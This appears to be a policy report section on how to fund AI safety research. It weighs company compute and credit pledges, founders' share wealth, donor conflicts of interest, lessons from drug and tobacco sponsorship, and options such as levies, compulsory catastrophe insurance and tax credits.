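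Poorer countries have good reason to put access to AI first, since they have few frontier developers and a lot to gain from it. They also form a majority at the UN, so a donor that wanted to pay for verification through the UN would need a separate account with its own rules. Otherwise, the other members would vote to spend the money on something else.

The larger problem is who would contribute. UN funding of this kind is voluntary, and the Trump administration has little enthusiasm for global AI institutions. If the United States stayed out and China became the largest donor, American officials would not trust a verification device the fund had paid for. Verification money from the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China has proposed, would raise the same problem, but the organization could still pay for testing in countries that use Chinese models.

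Development banks have more money than the UN, but they mostly lend it. A country can repay a loan for a data centre from the rent customers pay, but a published method for detecting deception in AI models earns no income, so a bank would have to support it with grants. The United States and China are both members of the World Bank, and both have contributed to the Pandemic Fund, which the Bank already hosts. The fund pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries, which again is capacity-building more than research.

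Crop research is a closer precedent. Since 1971 the World Bank has helped support CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres whose seeds and findings are meant for use across the developing world. This meant that no single country had to pay for a better variety of wheat that its neighbours would also plant. The bank could easily defend the spending because farmers in the countries that borrow from it used the results. It would struggle to defend funding a device that checks American and Chinese data centres on the same grounds, but it could defend funding tests of the AI models that hospitals and tax offices in borrowing countries are starting to use.

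## Company compute, founders' wealth and the independence of research

Companies and rich donors can act faster than governments and development banks, and in 2026 several of them made pledges larger than most public programmes. Much of this is computing time, product access or shares, so the headline sums are hard to compare with cash. Many of the donors also profit from the AI systems the research is supposed to examine.

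### Nvidia's $250 million of compute

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing resources worth $250 million to Britain over five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. This is a contribution in kind, meaning support given as computing time, model access or staff instead of money. The pledge averages $50 million a year, which at $2.50 per chip-hour would rent 20 million chip-hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips around the clock. The same amount could cover nearly 700 small data-filtering experiments a year at $73,000 each.

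Nvidia will pay British cloud companies to supply the computing time, but it has not yet settled the providers or the commercial terms. The terms matter because "valued at $250 million" could refer to list prices or to the lower prices that large customers pay. If it refers to list prices and large customers normally get 30% off, researchers could have bought the same computing time for $175 million.

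Some of the money may also return to Nvidia. Suppose the cloud companies spend half of each year's $50 million on Nvidia chips they would not otherwise have bought, and Nvidia makes 70 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales. Nvidia would get back $17.5 million, so the year's gift would cost it $32.5 million.

It is also unclear how much of the compute will go to safety research. Most of it is for the wider British safety and security community, and the rest is for Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. BOLD aims to develop systems that learn more efficiently and adapt to new situations, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. Nvidia says the compute is for the safety and security of AI agents, but its plans for these partners include "fundamental agentic foundation models",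 which sounds closer to building agents than to making them safe. Some projects will use Nvidia's security software. Their findings could help everyone, but Nvidia would also get its product tested for free.

Nvidia's gift of compute doesn't pay salaries, and a university can't exchange it for the money to fund another student. The government is making up to £60 million available to the two laboratories over six years, or about £10 million a year, while Nvidia's compute for the whole country is worth about £37 million a year. BOLD plans to start with 12 fellows and 18 PhD students, and has £2 million for hiring doctoral students, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026). If that sum covered only the first 18 students, it would come to about £111,000 each.

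### What a credit costs its giver

Model credits work like a gift card, because the recipient can use the giver's models until the charges reach a set amount. The company sets the prices, and supplying the service usually costs it less than it charges:

cost to the giver = face value × share used × cost of supplying £1 of credit

If a developer gave a laboratory £100 million in computing credits, the cost to the developer would depend on what it would otherwise have done with its chips.

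| Where the computing time comes from | Cost of supplying £1 of credit | Cost if the laboratory uses it all |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that would have stood idle | 10p, mostly for electricity | £10 million |
| Extra chips that the company rents | 40p | £40 million |
| Chips that would have served customers paying 20% below list price | 80p | £80 million |

If the laboratory uses only 60% of the credits, each of these costs falls by 40%. The company can announce a £100 million gift in every case.

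The value of the credits to the laboratory is different again. If it were given £100 million in cash, it might spend £30 million on AI models and the rest on scientists and equipment, so it would have little use for much of £100 million in credits. The company could also raise its prices by 25%, which would cut what the credits buy by a fifth. A pledge of a set number of chip-hours, or a set amount of use of a named model, would be easier to check.

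The largest recent gift of this kind went to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government is setting up as an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. If the laboratory used all £200 million of credits, the two companies would spend between £20 million and £160 million at the invented company's costs, so it would be misleading to call it a £300 million laboratory.

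The text gives no period for the credits, but spread over five years they would be worth £40 million a year, or £400,000 a year for each member of a scientific staff of 100. Researchers running large numbers of AI agents might use that much, but most biologists probably would not. The public money or other donors would have to pay for salaries, laboratory space and experiments on real pathogens.

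The companies' promise of "trusted access" may be worth more than the credits. Public versions of AI models often refuse detailed questions about pathogens, which frustrates people who design vaccines, and no university can get those refusals lifted by paying the list price. But a laboratory that builds its methods around one company's restricted model will find it hard to switch when the credits run out, and even harder to criticise the company.

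Only part of the laboratory's work is AI safety research. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both would limit the harm if someone used AI to make a pathogen, but they would be just as useful against a natural outbreak. The government also has close links with its donors. Reid reported that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the laboratory on Anthropic's behalf, had previously been the prime minister's AI adviser. There is no sign that this affected the deal, but it is a good reason to publish the terms.

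### When access is not research

In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, along with technical support and training. The first recipients will be mostly American operators of essential services, such as electricity grids, water utilities and community banks, according to The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026).

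This is a safety measure, but very little of it looks like research. If a water company uses the tools to fix a weakness, its customers are safer, but the next water company still has to find and fix its own. Research would produce something others could use without OpenAI's help, such as a published comparison of which defences stopped AI agents and which failed. Spending 1% of the $1 billion on such studies would provide $10 million, about as much as the initial commitment to the industry's AI Safety Fund.

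The word "subsidised" also leaves the size of the gift unclear. If a utility pays $40,000 for a service with a list price of $100,000, OpenAI could count either the $60,000 discount or the full $100,000. OpenAI may also gain a customer who pays the full price in later years. This doesn't make the programme a bad idea, but adding $1 billion to a total for AI safety research would dwarf nearly everything else in it.

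### Fortunes held in AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion when the company restructured in October 2025. It named two areas, health and "AI resilience", but set no deadline and did not say how much each would get. It described resilience broadly enough to include both research and buying security products. Safety research would get $250 million a year if it received a tenth of the money over ten years, but $10 million a year if it received 1% over 25 years. The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so how much it can pay depends on the success of the company it is supposed to oversee.

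Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued the pledge at $112 billion at the sale price. The founders had not increased the share they promised. If the share price halved, the pledge would be worth $56 billion.

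The share sale makes it much easier to turn the pledge into money. Previously, employees could sell shares only when the company arranged a sale, as it did in February for up to $6 billion. Now the shares have a public price and a large market, though many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. The 5% of its shares that the company has separately promised to a public benefit fund would be worth about $75 billion at the same valuation.

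Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety research. At least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for donations. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told WFTV that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". American private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, but this rule doesn't apply to donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants.

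If the founders put the full $112 billion into private foundations, a 5% payout would be $5.6 billion a year. If 5% of that went to AI safety research, the field would gain $280 million a year, more than twice the higher estimate of the British institute's annual funding. This would pay for about 465 grants a year at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000, but that project shortlisted only 101 proposals. Donors on this scale would soon run out of good proposals to fund and would have to train researchers and set up new organisations.

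Existing foundations are already making larger grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted $160 million to Resolution, about three and a half times what it allocated to AI safety in 2023. Resolution can rely on only $108 million of this, because the other $52 million is conditional.

### Is Anthropic's leadership the field's only funder?

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement accusing the company of stepping back from its safety commitments. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The centre has also claimed that Anthropic's leaders are almost the only funders of the AI safety field. If so, few safety researchers could criticise the company without risking their funding.

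Recent commitments don't support the claim as it stands.

| Recipient or programme | Amount and status | Who pays | Financial link to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £360 million (about $482 million), allocated or announced | British taxpayers | None |
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million (about US$214 million), announced | Canadian and German taxpayers | None |
| British researchers | $250 million of compute, pledged | Nvidia | Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest in Anthropic |
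| Resolution | $160 million, partly conditional | Coefficient Giving | Its largest donor's foundation holds Anthropic shares |
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million), available | Governments, companies and foundations | Anthropic is one of the backers |

Governments in three countries have promised nearly $700 million of taxpayers' money in the first two rows of the table alone, although over several years and not entirely for research. Other developers also pay for safety work on their own models. The Anthropic founders have not yet given most of the money they pledged.

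It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that many independent safety groups depend on a few donors, some of whose wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is Coefficient Giving's biggest funder. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025, and Forbes has estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. If Anthropic were valued at $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth up to $12 billion. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

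The writer Kevin Bass claims that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares compromise METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. He argues that the shares help to fund foundations that support METR, which then gives Anthropic favourable reviews. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR says it refuses money from AI developers, though it accepts free use of their models for testing.

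These replies answer the suggestion that Moskovitz is enriching himself, but not the whole objection. A foundation with valuable Anthropic shares can make more grants when the company does well, so its staff have a reason to want good news about the company even if nobody gets richer. However, METR's recent work is not always favorable to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that METR questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low.

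The prospect of future money can also influence people. A researcher who hopes to get a grant from an Anthropic founder in 2028 may soften a paper in 2026, and no grant database would show it. But plenty of people still attack the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. The critics have interests too. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a rival developer, and one of xAI's co-founders signed the statement.

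Some of the journalists who cover these conflicts also depend on the same donors. The publication Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and without that disclosure readers could not take the funding into account.

### What industry money did in medicine and tobacco

Medicine has much better evidence on how a funder's interests affect research. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked, so if 50 of 100 other studies reported this, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

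The usual checks on the quality of a trial did not explain the difference. It may arise because companies choose comparisons they expect to win, for instance by testing a new drug against too low a dose of an old one. Such a trial can follow every rule and still mislead doctors. But companies may also pick more promising drugs to test, so some of the 27% may not be bias.

The gap was far larger in research on passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The difference remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for the articles' quality, topic and peer-review status.

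The tobacco companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, so this does not prove that their money changed anyone's mind. The public got a distorted picture either way. A developer that funds only researchers who are optimistic about its methods could have the same effect, even if it never asks them to change what they write.

AI safety work includes both kinds of study. A test with fixed tasks and a published scoring rule resembles a drug trial, while a judgment that a model's overall risk is low is more like a review article, because it leaves more room for opinion. The evidence from medicine and tobacco suggests that such judgments are the greater concern. But even in a fixed test, the tester decides how hard to try to elicit a dangerous ability. An evaluator who stops after ten failed attempts may report that a model can't do something it would have done on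 the fiftieth.

### Protecting research from its funders

The simplest protection is a contract that lets researchers publish whatever they find. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, did not have one when she compared a leading thyroid drug with cheaper versions. The manufacturer had paid for the study, expecting its drug to perform better, but she found the cheaper versions worked as well. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish, and the company used that requirement to delay the paper until 1997, more than six years after she finished the study.

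OpenAI accepted better terms for a small gift in November 2026, when it pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. The teams keep control of their conclusions, and the network will publish findings even when they are negative or inconclusive, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). These terms would have protected Dong. But OpenAI did not name the teams or explain how they would divide the money. The right to publish is also not much use to a team studying how children use ChatGPT unless it has access to OpenAI's records.

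Funders should also publish any conditions they attach to a gift. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an American advocacy group, and barred it from using the money to influence federal elections. Many journalists assumed the money would pay for election advertising, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The restriction may have been sensible for an advocacy gift, but a hidden condition on a research grant would do more damage, because readers would not know which questions the researchers had agreed to avoid.

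An arm's-length panel, whose members choose projects without instructions from the funders, can work well or badly depending on who controls it. American tobacco companies financed the Council for Tobacco Research, which had a board of respected scientists, but the companies' lawyers selected some "special projects" that bypassed the board's scientific review. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study air pollution, has a stronger design. The American government and the motor industry each pay about half of its core budget, and neither selects the studies. Industry groups had disputed research linking fine particles to early death, and in 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that largely confirmed the link. A similar institute for AI, funded by governments and developers, could test developers' safety claims.

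Having several funders also helps, but only if they don't all run into trouble at once. Suppose a laboratory has three equal donors, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. If all three depend on the same company's share price, it could be close to 10%.

The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was one of AI safety's largest donors until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. The staff of his Future Fund resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later sought records of $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety. The LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* lists Anthropic's early investors in its title. All three have also been major donors to AI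 safety, so separate donors can be much less independent than they look when they have invested in the same company.

Donors could reduce this risk by selling their AI shares. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages investments without telling the owner what they are, does little until the trustee has sold the original shares and bought something else, because until then the owner knows what the trust holds. A foundation can sell its shares fairly easily. Founders who still run a company cannot stop caring about its value, and they could lose control of it if they sold most of their shares, so their grants also need an independent panel.

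Paying in advance also protects researchers. Resolution can rely on its $108 million of unconditional money even if it publishes something its donor dislikes. An endowment or a five-year grant with no annual renewal would give a smaller group the same protection. However, a funder that pays in advance can't easily stop funding work that turns out to be poor, so advance funding suits experienced teams better than new ones.

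Funding alone does not make an evaluator independent if it needs the developer's permission to work. In April 2026 Britain's institute was the only non-American government body with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from the public. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." But if access depends on a company's goodwill, the company can shut out an evaluator after one damaging report.

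METR has the same problem, even though it announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months and could probably pay for the ordinary model use it now gets free. A contract could guarantee access for three years, set a minimum testing time before each release, and forbid the developer from withdrawing access because of what the evaluator publishes. An outside arbitrator would need to settle disputes within days, because a ruling after the release would be too late.

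## Levies, compulsory insurance and tax relief

A developer that supports AI safety research voluntarily can withdraw its money or its models after one unwelcome report, but it can't stop paying a tax. A government that wants steadier funding can impose a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry whose proceeds the law reserves for a stated purpose. It can also require developers to buy insurance from insurers that have their own reasons to fund research, or cut taxes for developers that do more research themselves. A levy or an insurance mandate also covers companies that would otherwise benefit from the research without helping to pay for it.

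### What to charge

If frontier developers earned $100 billion a year between them, a levy of 0.5% on revenue would raise $500 million. They probably earn more than that already. In August 2026 Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and in September Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. At those rates the two companies alone would owe about $675 million a year. (Both figures project recent sales over a full year, so revenue for the past twelve months was probably lower.)

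In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) discuss a "user fee or safety levy" on the companies whose activities create a need for oversight. The revenue would fund testing tools, audits, incident reporting and standards, only some of which is research. By their account, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in fiscal 2026, and the levy would raise about nine times as much.

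Who pays a levy depends on what it is charged on. The three invented developers below have combined revenue of $100 billion, spend $100 billion on compute and invest $100 billion in buildings and chips. A 0.5% levy on any of these amounts raises $500 million, but each company's share changes with the amount chosen.

| Developer | Levy on revenue | Levy on compute | Levy on capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
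| Sells subscriptions and rents its chips | $300 million | $175 million | $25 million |
| Cloud company with its own models | $200 million | $275 million | $475 million |
| New laboratory with no product yet | Nothing | $50 million | Nothing |

Revenue is the easiest levy base to audit because companies already keep accounts of it. Its main weakness is that a new laboratory with no revenue pays nothing, even if it is training a model as dangerous as any other company's. A cloud company also has to report how much of its income from search or office software comes from AI, and it will report as small a share as it can. Faivre and Cen suggest holding companies to their own marketing, so that a company that advertises a product as AI would struggle to tell the tax office otherwise.

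Compute shows who is creating the danger better than sales do. A charge on sales would miss most of the compute spending of the developer whose accounts Gan cites, because that compute did not serve paying customers. But a company that runs its own chips pays no rent on them, so the government would have to charge a fixed amount per chip-hour. At a market rent of $2.50 an hour, a 0.5% charge comes to 1.25 cents per chip-hour. If the next generation of chips did twice as much work in an hour, the charge on each operation would halve unless the government raised the hourly amount.

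A compute levy would also apply to safety experiments. Exempting them would give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research, but the incentive would be small at a rate of 0.5%, because relabelling $100 million of compute would save only $500,000.

Capital spending is the worst of the three bases for a levy. A 0.5% charge on the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 would raise $3.6 billion, but some of their data centres will serve customers who never use AI. The charge would also fall on whoever owns the chips, so a developer could reduce its bill by renting them. A levy on revenue, with a compute charge for developers that train large models but sell little, would cover all three companies in the table.

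The government would probably exempt small companies, and it would need to design the exemption carefully. If the levy applied to all of a company's revenue once that revenue passed $1 billion, a company earning $1.01 billion would owe $5.05 million, while one earning $0.99 billion would owe nothing. Some companies would split in two to stay below the threshold. If the levy applied only to revenue above $1 billion, the company earning $1.01 billion would owe $50,000 and have little reason to split.

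### Who bears the charge, and who spends it

The company that pays a levy may not be the one that bears its cost. A developer could pass a 0.5% levy on to its customers by adding 10 cents to a $20 monthly subscription. This is easiest when all its rivals owe the levy too. If customers can switch to a free model that they run on their own computers, more of the cost falls on the developer's shareholders or staff. Faivre and Cen warn that a badly designed tax could fall on poorer users and on small companies that build products with other companies' models. At a rate of 0.5%, the harm to them would be slight.

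A developer could also offset the levy by cutting its own safety research. If a company owes $300 million and cuts $100 million from that research, the levy adds at most $200 million of research. The other $100 million may still do some good if an independent body chooses better projects than the company did, but the government is likely to claim a larger benefit than that.

Faivre and Cen point out that money from a levy may go to general spending unless the law reserves it. Even if the law does, the money may not be spent. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, about $750 million a year in the later years, for a permanent store for their waste, but the government never opened one. By the time it stopped collecting the fee in 2014, under a court order, the fund held about $30 billion. An AI levy would need a spending body that already had staff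 and projects, and a rate that started low and rose as the body found more good research to fund.

### Proposals so far

Few people have proposed a levy specifically for AI safety research. *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes taxing the data that developers use to train general-purpose models, and lists safety research as one possible use of the revenue. The tax is mainly meant to slow progress towards very advanced AI, so if it works, developers will use less data and the revenue will shrink. A low charge on something companies will keep doing would be a steadier source of research funding.

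The AI Futures Project's plan would let developers donate compute to non-profit safety groups instead of meeting a minimum share themselves. This works much like a levy collected in chip-hours.

American politicians have mostly wanted AI taxes for purposes other than safety research. The bill text from Senator Sanders's office includes an excise tax on "systemically important AI companies", which Faivre and Cen describe as a one-time tax, based on company stock, to start a public wealth fund. The bill cites proposals for such funds by OpenAI and Anthropic. Senator Mark Kelly wants contributions from technology firms to pay for workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxes on "relevant companies" as one way to fund a universal basic income, according to Fortune (2026).

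Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on the tokens that a model processes, to replace the revenue governments lose if AI displaces workers. In their example, a company that sells $1 of tokens pays 10 cents. Cloud providers would check the token count, and where they couldn't, the government would apply an average for that kind of model or demand a full inspection. Spending a twentieth of the revenue on research would provide as much as a 0.5% levy on the same sales. However, the proposal would exempt sales to other businesses, which would remove a large part of developers' revenue from the tax base.

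In the United States, a levy has a political advantage over most AI laws because the Senate can pass a tax with a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Reconciliation excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so rules on how a research body picks its projects might have to go in a separate bill. The president can veto either bill.

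### What drug and tobacco companies pay their regulator

US law has required drug makers to pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. In fiscal 2025, a company owed about $4.3 million for a drug application with clinical data, plus an annual fee of roughly $404,000 for each approved product. By the early 2020s, industry fees funded about two thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

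The drug fees mainly sped up approvals. The agency hired more reviewers, and the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. The law also contains a safeguard that an AI levy should copy. The agency may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level, which stops legislators from replacing public money with industry money.

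The FDA's independence did suffer in some ways. Every five years, it negotiates with the industry over what the fees will pay for and how quickly it will work. For the first ten years, it couldn't spend the fees on monitoring side effects after approval. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. An AI institute that depended on fees for testing models before release could face the same pressure to finish quickly, and could also neglect problems that appear after release.

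The tobacco fees, which Faivre and Cen mention as a precedent, are a better model. Congress has fixed the total at $712 million a year since fiscal 2019, and companies pay according to their share of the market. The companies get no faster service in return and have no regular negotiations where they could ask for it. The formula also gives companies a reason to watch each other. If AI developers owed a fixed $500 million and one of them hid a tenth of the industry's revenue, its rivals would have to make up the difference.

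### Insurance that pays for research

A flat levy costs a careless developer as much as a careful one. Trout makes this objection to America's oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. He argues that the fund compensates victims but gives companies no reason to prevent spills. An insurer can charge careless customers more, or refuse to cover them. It also pays the claims, so it gains from research that prevents accidents. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the government did.

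Insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout judges compulsory insurance by whether the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents more than make up for this.

He thinks most mandates would fail the test. If a government made every AI company carry $100 million of cover for ordinary accidents, insurers would compete on price and learn about the risks only as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would use "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and so in effect insure themselves.

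Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, each for about $2 billion or more, against named catastrophes such as critical infrastructure failures and biological weapons attacks. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover its own risks, and require developers to use an insurer with a high financial rating. From conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge 6–10% of the coverage limit for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and to refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

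Trout wants to use that refusal to make the developers cooperate. The government would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies form a joint association if the developers didn't. A mutual would return any surplus to its members, so developers would probably prefer it. Either the mutual or the association would almost certainly be the only insurer in its market.

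A single insurer has more reason to pay for research than several competing ones. Suppose a monitoring method costs $15 million to develop and lowers each developer's yearly chance of a $2 billion claim from 1% to 0.8%. An insurer covering one developer would save $4 million a year in expected claims, and rival insurers could benefit from the method without paying. An insurer covering five developers would save $20 million a year and recover the cost within a year. A government that required developers to join a single mutual would therefore also be making them fund research jointly.

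However, the mutual would probably provide only modest sums for research. If five developers each paid 6% of a $2 billion limit, premiums would total $600 million a year. The mutual would have to save most of that, because a single full claim would use up more than three years of premiums. If it spent 5% of premiums on research, that would be $30 million a year.

The insurer would also ignore most of the benefit to the public. If a catastrophe did $500 billion of damage, the insurer would pay only $2 billion. The monitoring method would be worth $5 billion a year to everyone, but the insurer would count only its $20 million saving. Trout expects that once the limit is high enough, raising it further would add little caution. He also argues that insurers work harder when one claim could ruin them, which may be true of inspections but is less convincing for research that costs more than the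 insurer could save.

Trout's plan also requires clear and strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took ordinary care. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping standards low. The insurer may also find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for safety. Critics doubt that insurers can judge how risky one developer is compared with another. Trout accepts that this is hard but replies that an insurer can still demand certain protections before it offers cover, as cyber insurers do.

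Even with these measures, Trout considers public grants "essential". He expects a mutual to fund research relevant to its members' current products, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to control untrustworthy AI agents. It would have no reason to fund a speculative new way of building AI that none of its members uses. Insurers also struggle with deliberate misuse and with harm that appears decades later.

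### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power companies insure each other to an unusual degree. The owner of a large reactor must carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more than that, every owner can owe up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, for a total of roughly $16 billion. An owner in Arizona therefore has a direct interest in how carefully another owner runs a plant in Pennsylvania.

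The nuclear industry's self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident centres on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a joint safety body that the industry funds. The institute inspects plants, does research and collects good practices. A company must belong to it to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses the inspections when it sets premiums. Free riding is therefore difficult, because a company that left the institute to save on dues would lose this insurance.

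In at least one case that Trout describes, the institute acted against a company that helped to fund it. It passed damaging information to the federal regulator and had the company's two top executives removed. But the institute keeps its ratings of plants confidential, so the public has to rely on the regulator. A similar body for AI might discuss developers' failures frankly with other developers but with nobody else. A law creating it could require it to publish its research and let it keep only its inspection reports secret.

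Compulsory insurance also seems not to be enough by itself, since the plant at Three Mile Island already had liability insurance from a specialised company when the accident happened. Trout takes this as evidence that mutuals do better than insurers with outside shareholders, which is plausible, though the accident had also just frightened the industry.

### Tax relief and relabelling

A government that doesn't want to compel anyone can pay developers through the tax system. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel argues for such a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to reward research on AI security and responsible AI development.

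A tax credit for safety research could work like the existing American research credit. Under the simpler of that credit's two methods, a company deducts from its tax bill 14% of its research spending above half its annual average for the previous three years. Suppose a developer has spent $200 million a year on safety research for three years and now spends $300 million. A safety credit on the same terms would cost taxpayers $28 million to encourage $100 million of extra research, and the developer would have received $14 million of that credit even if its spending had stayed at $200 million. A 14% credit on all safety research would cost taxpayers $42 million for the same increase.

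That is a good price if the new research is real. But ordinary research already qualifies for the existing credit, so a special safety credit changes behaviour only if it pays more, and the higher rate also rewards companies for relabelling other work. If the rate were 20 percentage points higher, a developer that reclassified $400 million of product reliability work as safety research would gain $80 million.

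Companies can respond to tax breaks by relabelling other expenses as research. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a policy that cut taxes for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending that firms reported. Tax inspectors could check whether those expenses were research at all. For a tax break on AI safety research, they would have to distinguish safety research from other AI research, which developers themselves find hard.

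A tax credit also gives no immediate benefit to a developer without taxable profits, unless the government pays it in cash. Universities and most non-profit groups pay no tax on their research income, so they would get nothing directly. The developer would still choose the projects.

American law already has a tax credit that avoids much of this. A company can claim 20% of what it pays to an energy research consortium, a non-profit with at least five unrelated contributors, none of which provides more than half the funding. A similar credit for AI safety would support pooled research. If a developer paid $50 million into a consortium, it would save $10 million in tax, and an inspector would need only the receipt and the consortium's list of contributors, not the developer's internal accounts. The developer could still move money from other outside researchers to the consortium and count it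 as new funding, but it couldn't claim the credit for its own product work.

### Companies that leave and countries that undercut

A developer can avoid a local charge on compute by training its models elsewhere, but whether it will do so depends on the rate. A developer that spends $30 billion on compute would owe $150 million at 0.5%, and moving would cost it more than that if computing were even 1% more expensive in the new location. At 10% it would owe $3 billion and have good reason to consider moving. Tsoy finds a similar limit for safety rules. In his analysis, a minimum safety level makes companies invest more, but a strict one can cut profits enough to drive the AI model's provider out of the market.

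A charge on sales is harder to escape. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens where customers use them instead of where the model runs, so a company that moved to Dubai would still pay on its sales in France. This tax would also let countries without frontier developers collect some of the money. Its main gap is models that people download and run on their own machines, because no sale takes place. If the levy were high, large customers would switch to such models, whose safeguards are often easier to remove.

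The greater danger for a small country is retaliation. Canada planned a 3% tax on the digital revenue of large technology companies, many of them American. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. A British or Canadian levy on AI sales would also fall mostly on American companies, and calling it a safety measure might not prevent retaliation.

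Countries could agree on a minimum levy rate so that none would gain much by undercutting the others. The global minimum tax on company profits, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, works this way. If a large multinational pays less than 15% in one country, other countries can collect the difference.

Suppose the members of an AI agreement set a minimum levy of 0.5%, and a developer with $50 billion of revenue moves to a country that charges 0.1%. It pays $50 million there instead of $250 million. If 60% of its sales are in member countries, those countries collect the missing 0.4% on $30 billion, or $120 million. The move saves the developer $80 million instead of $200 million, and the saving shrinks as more countries join.

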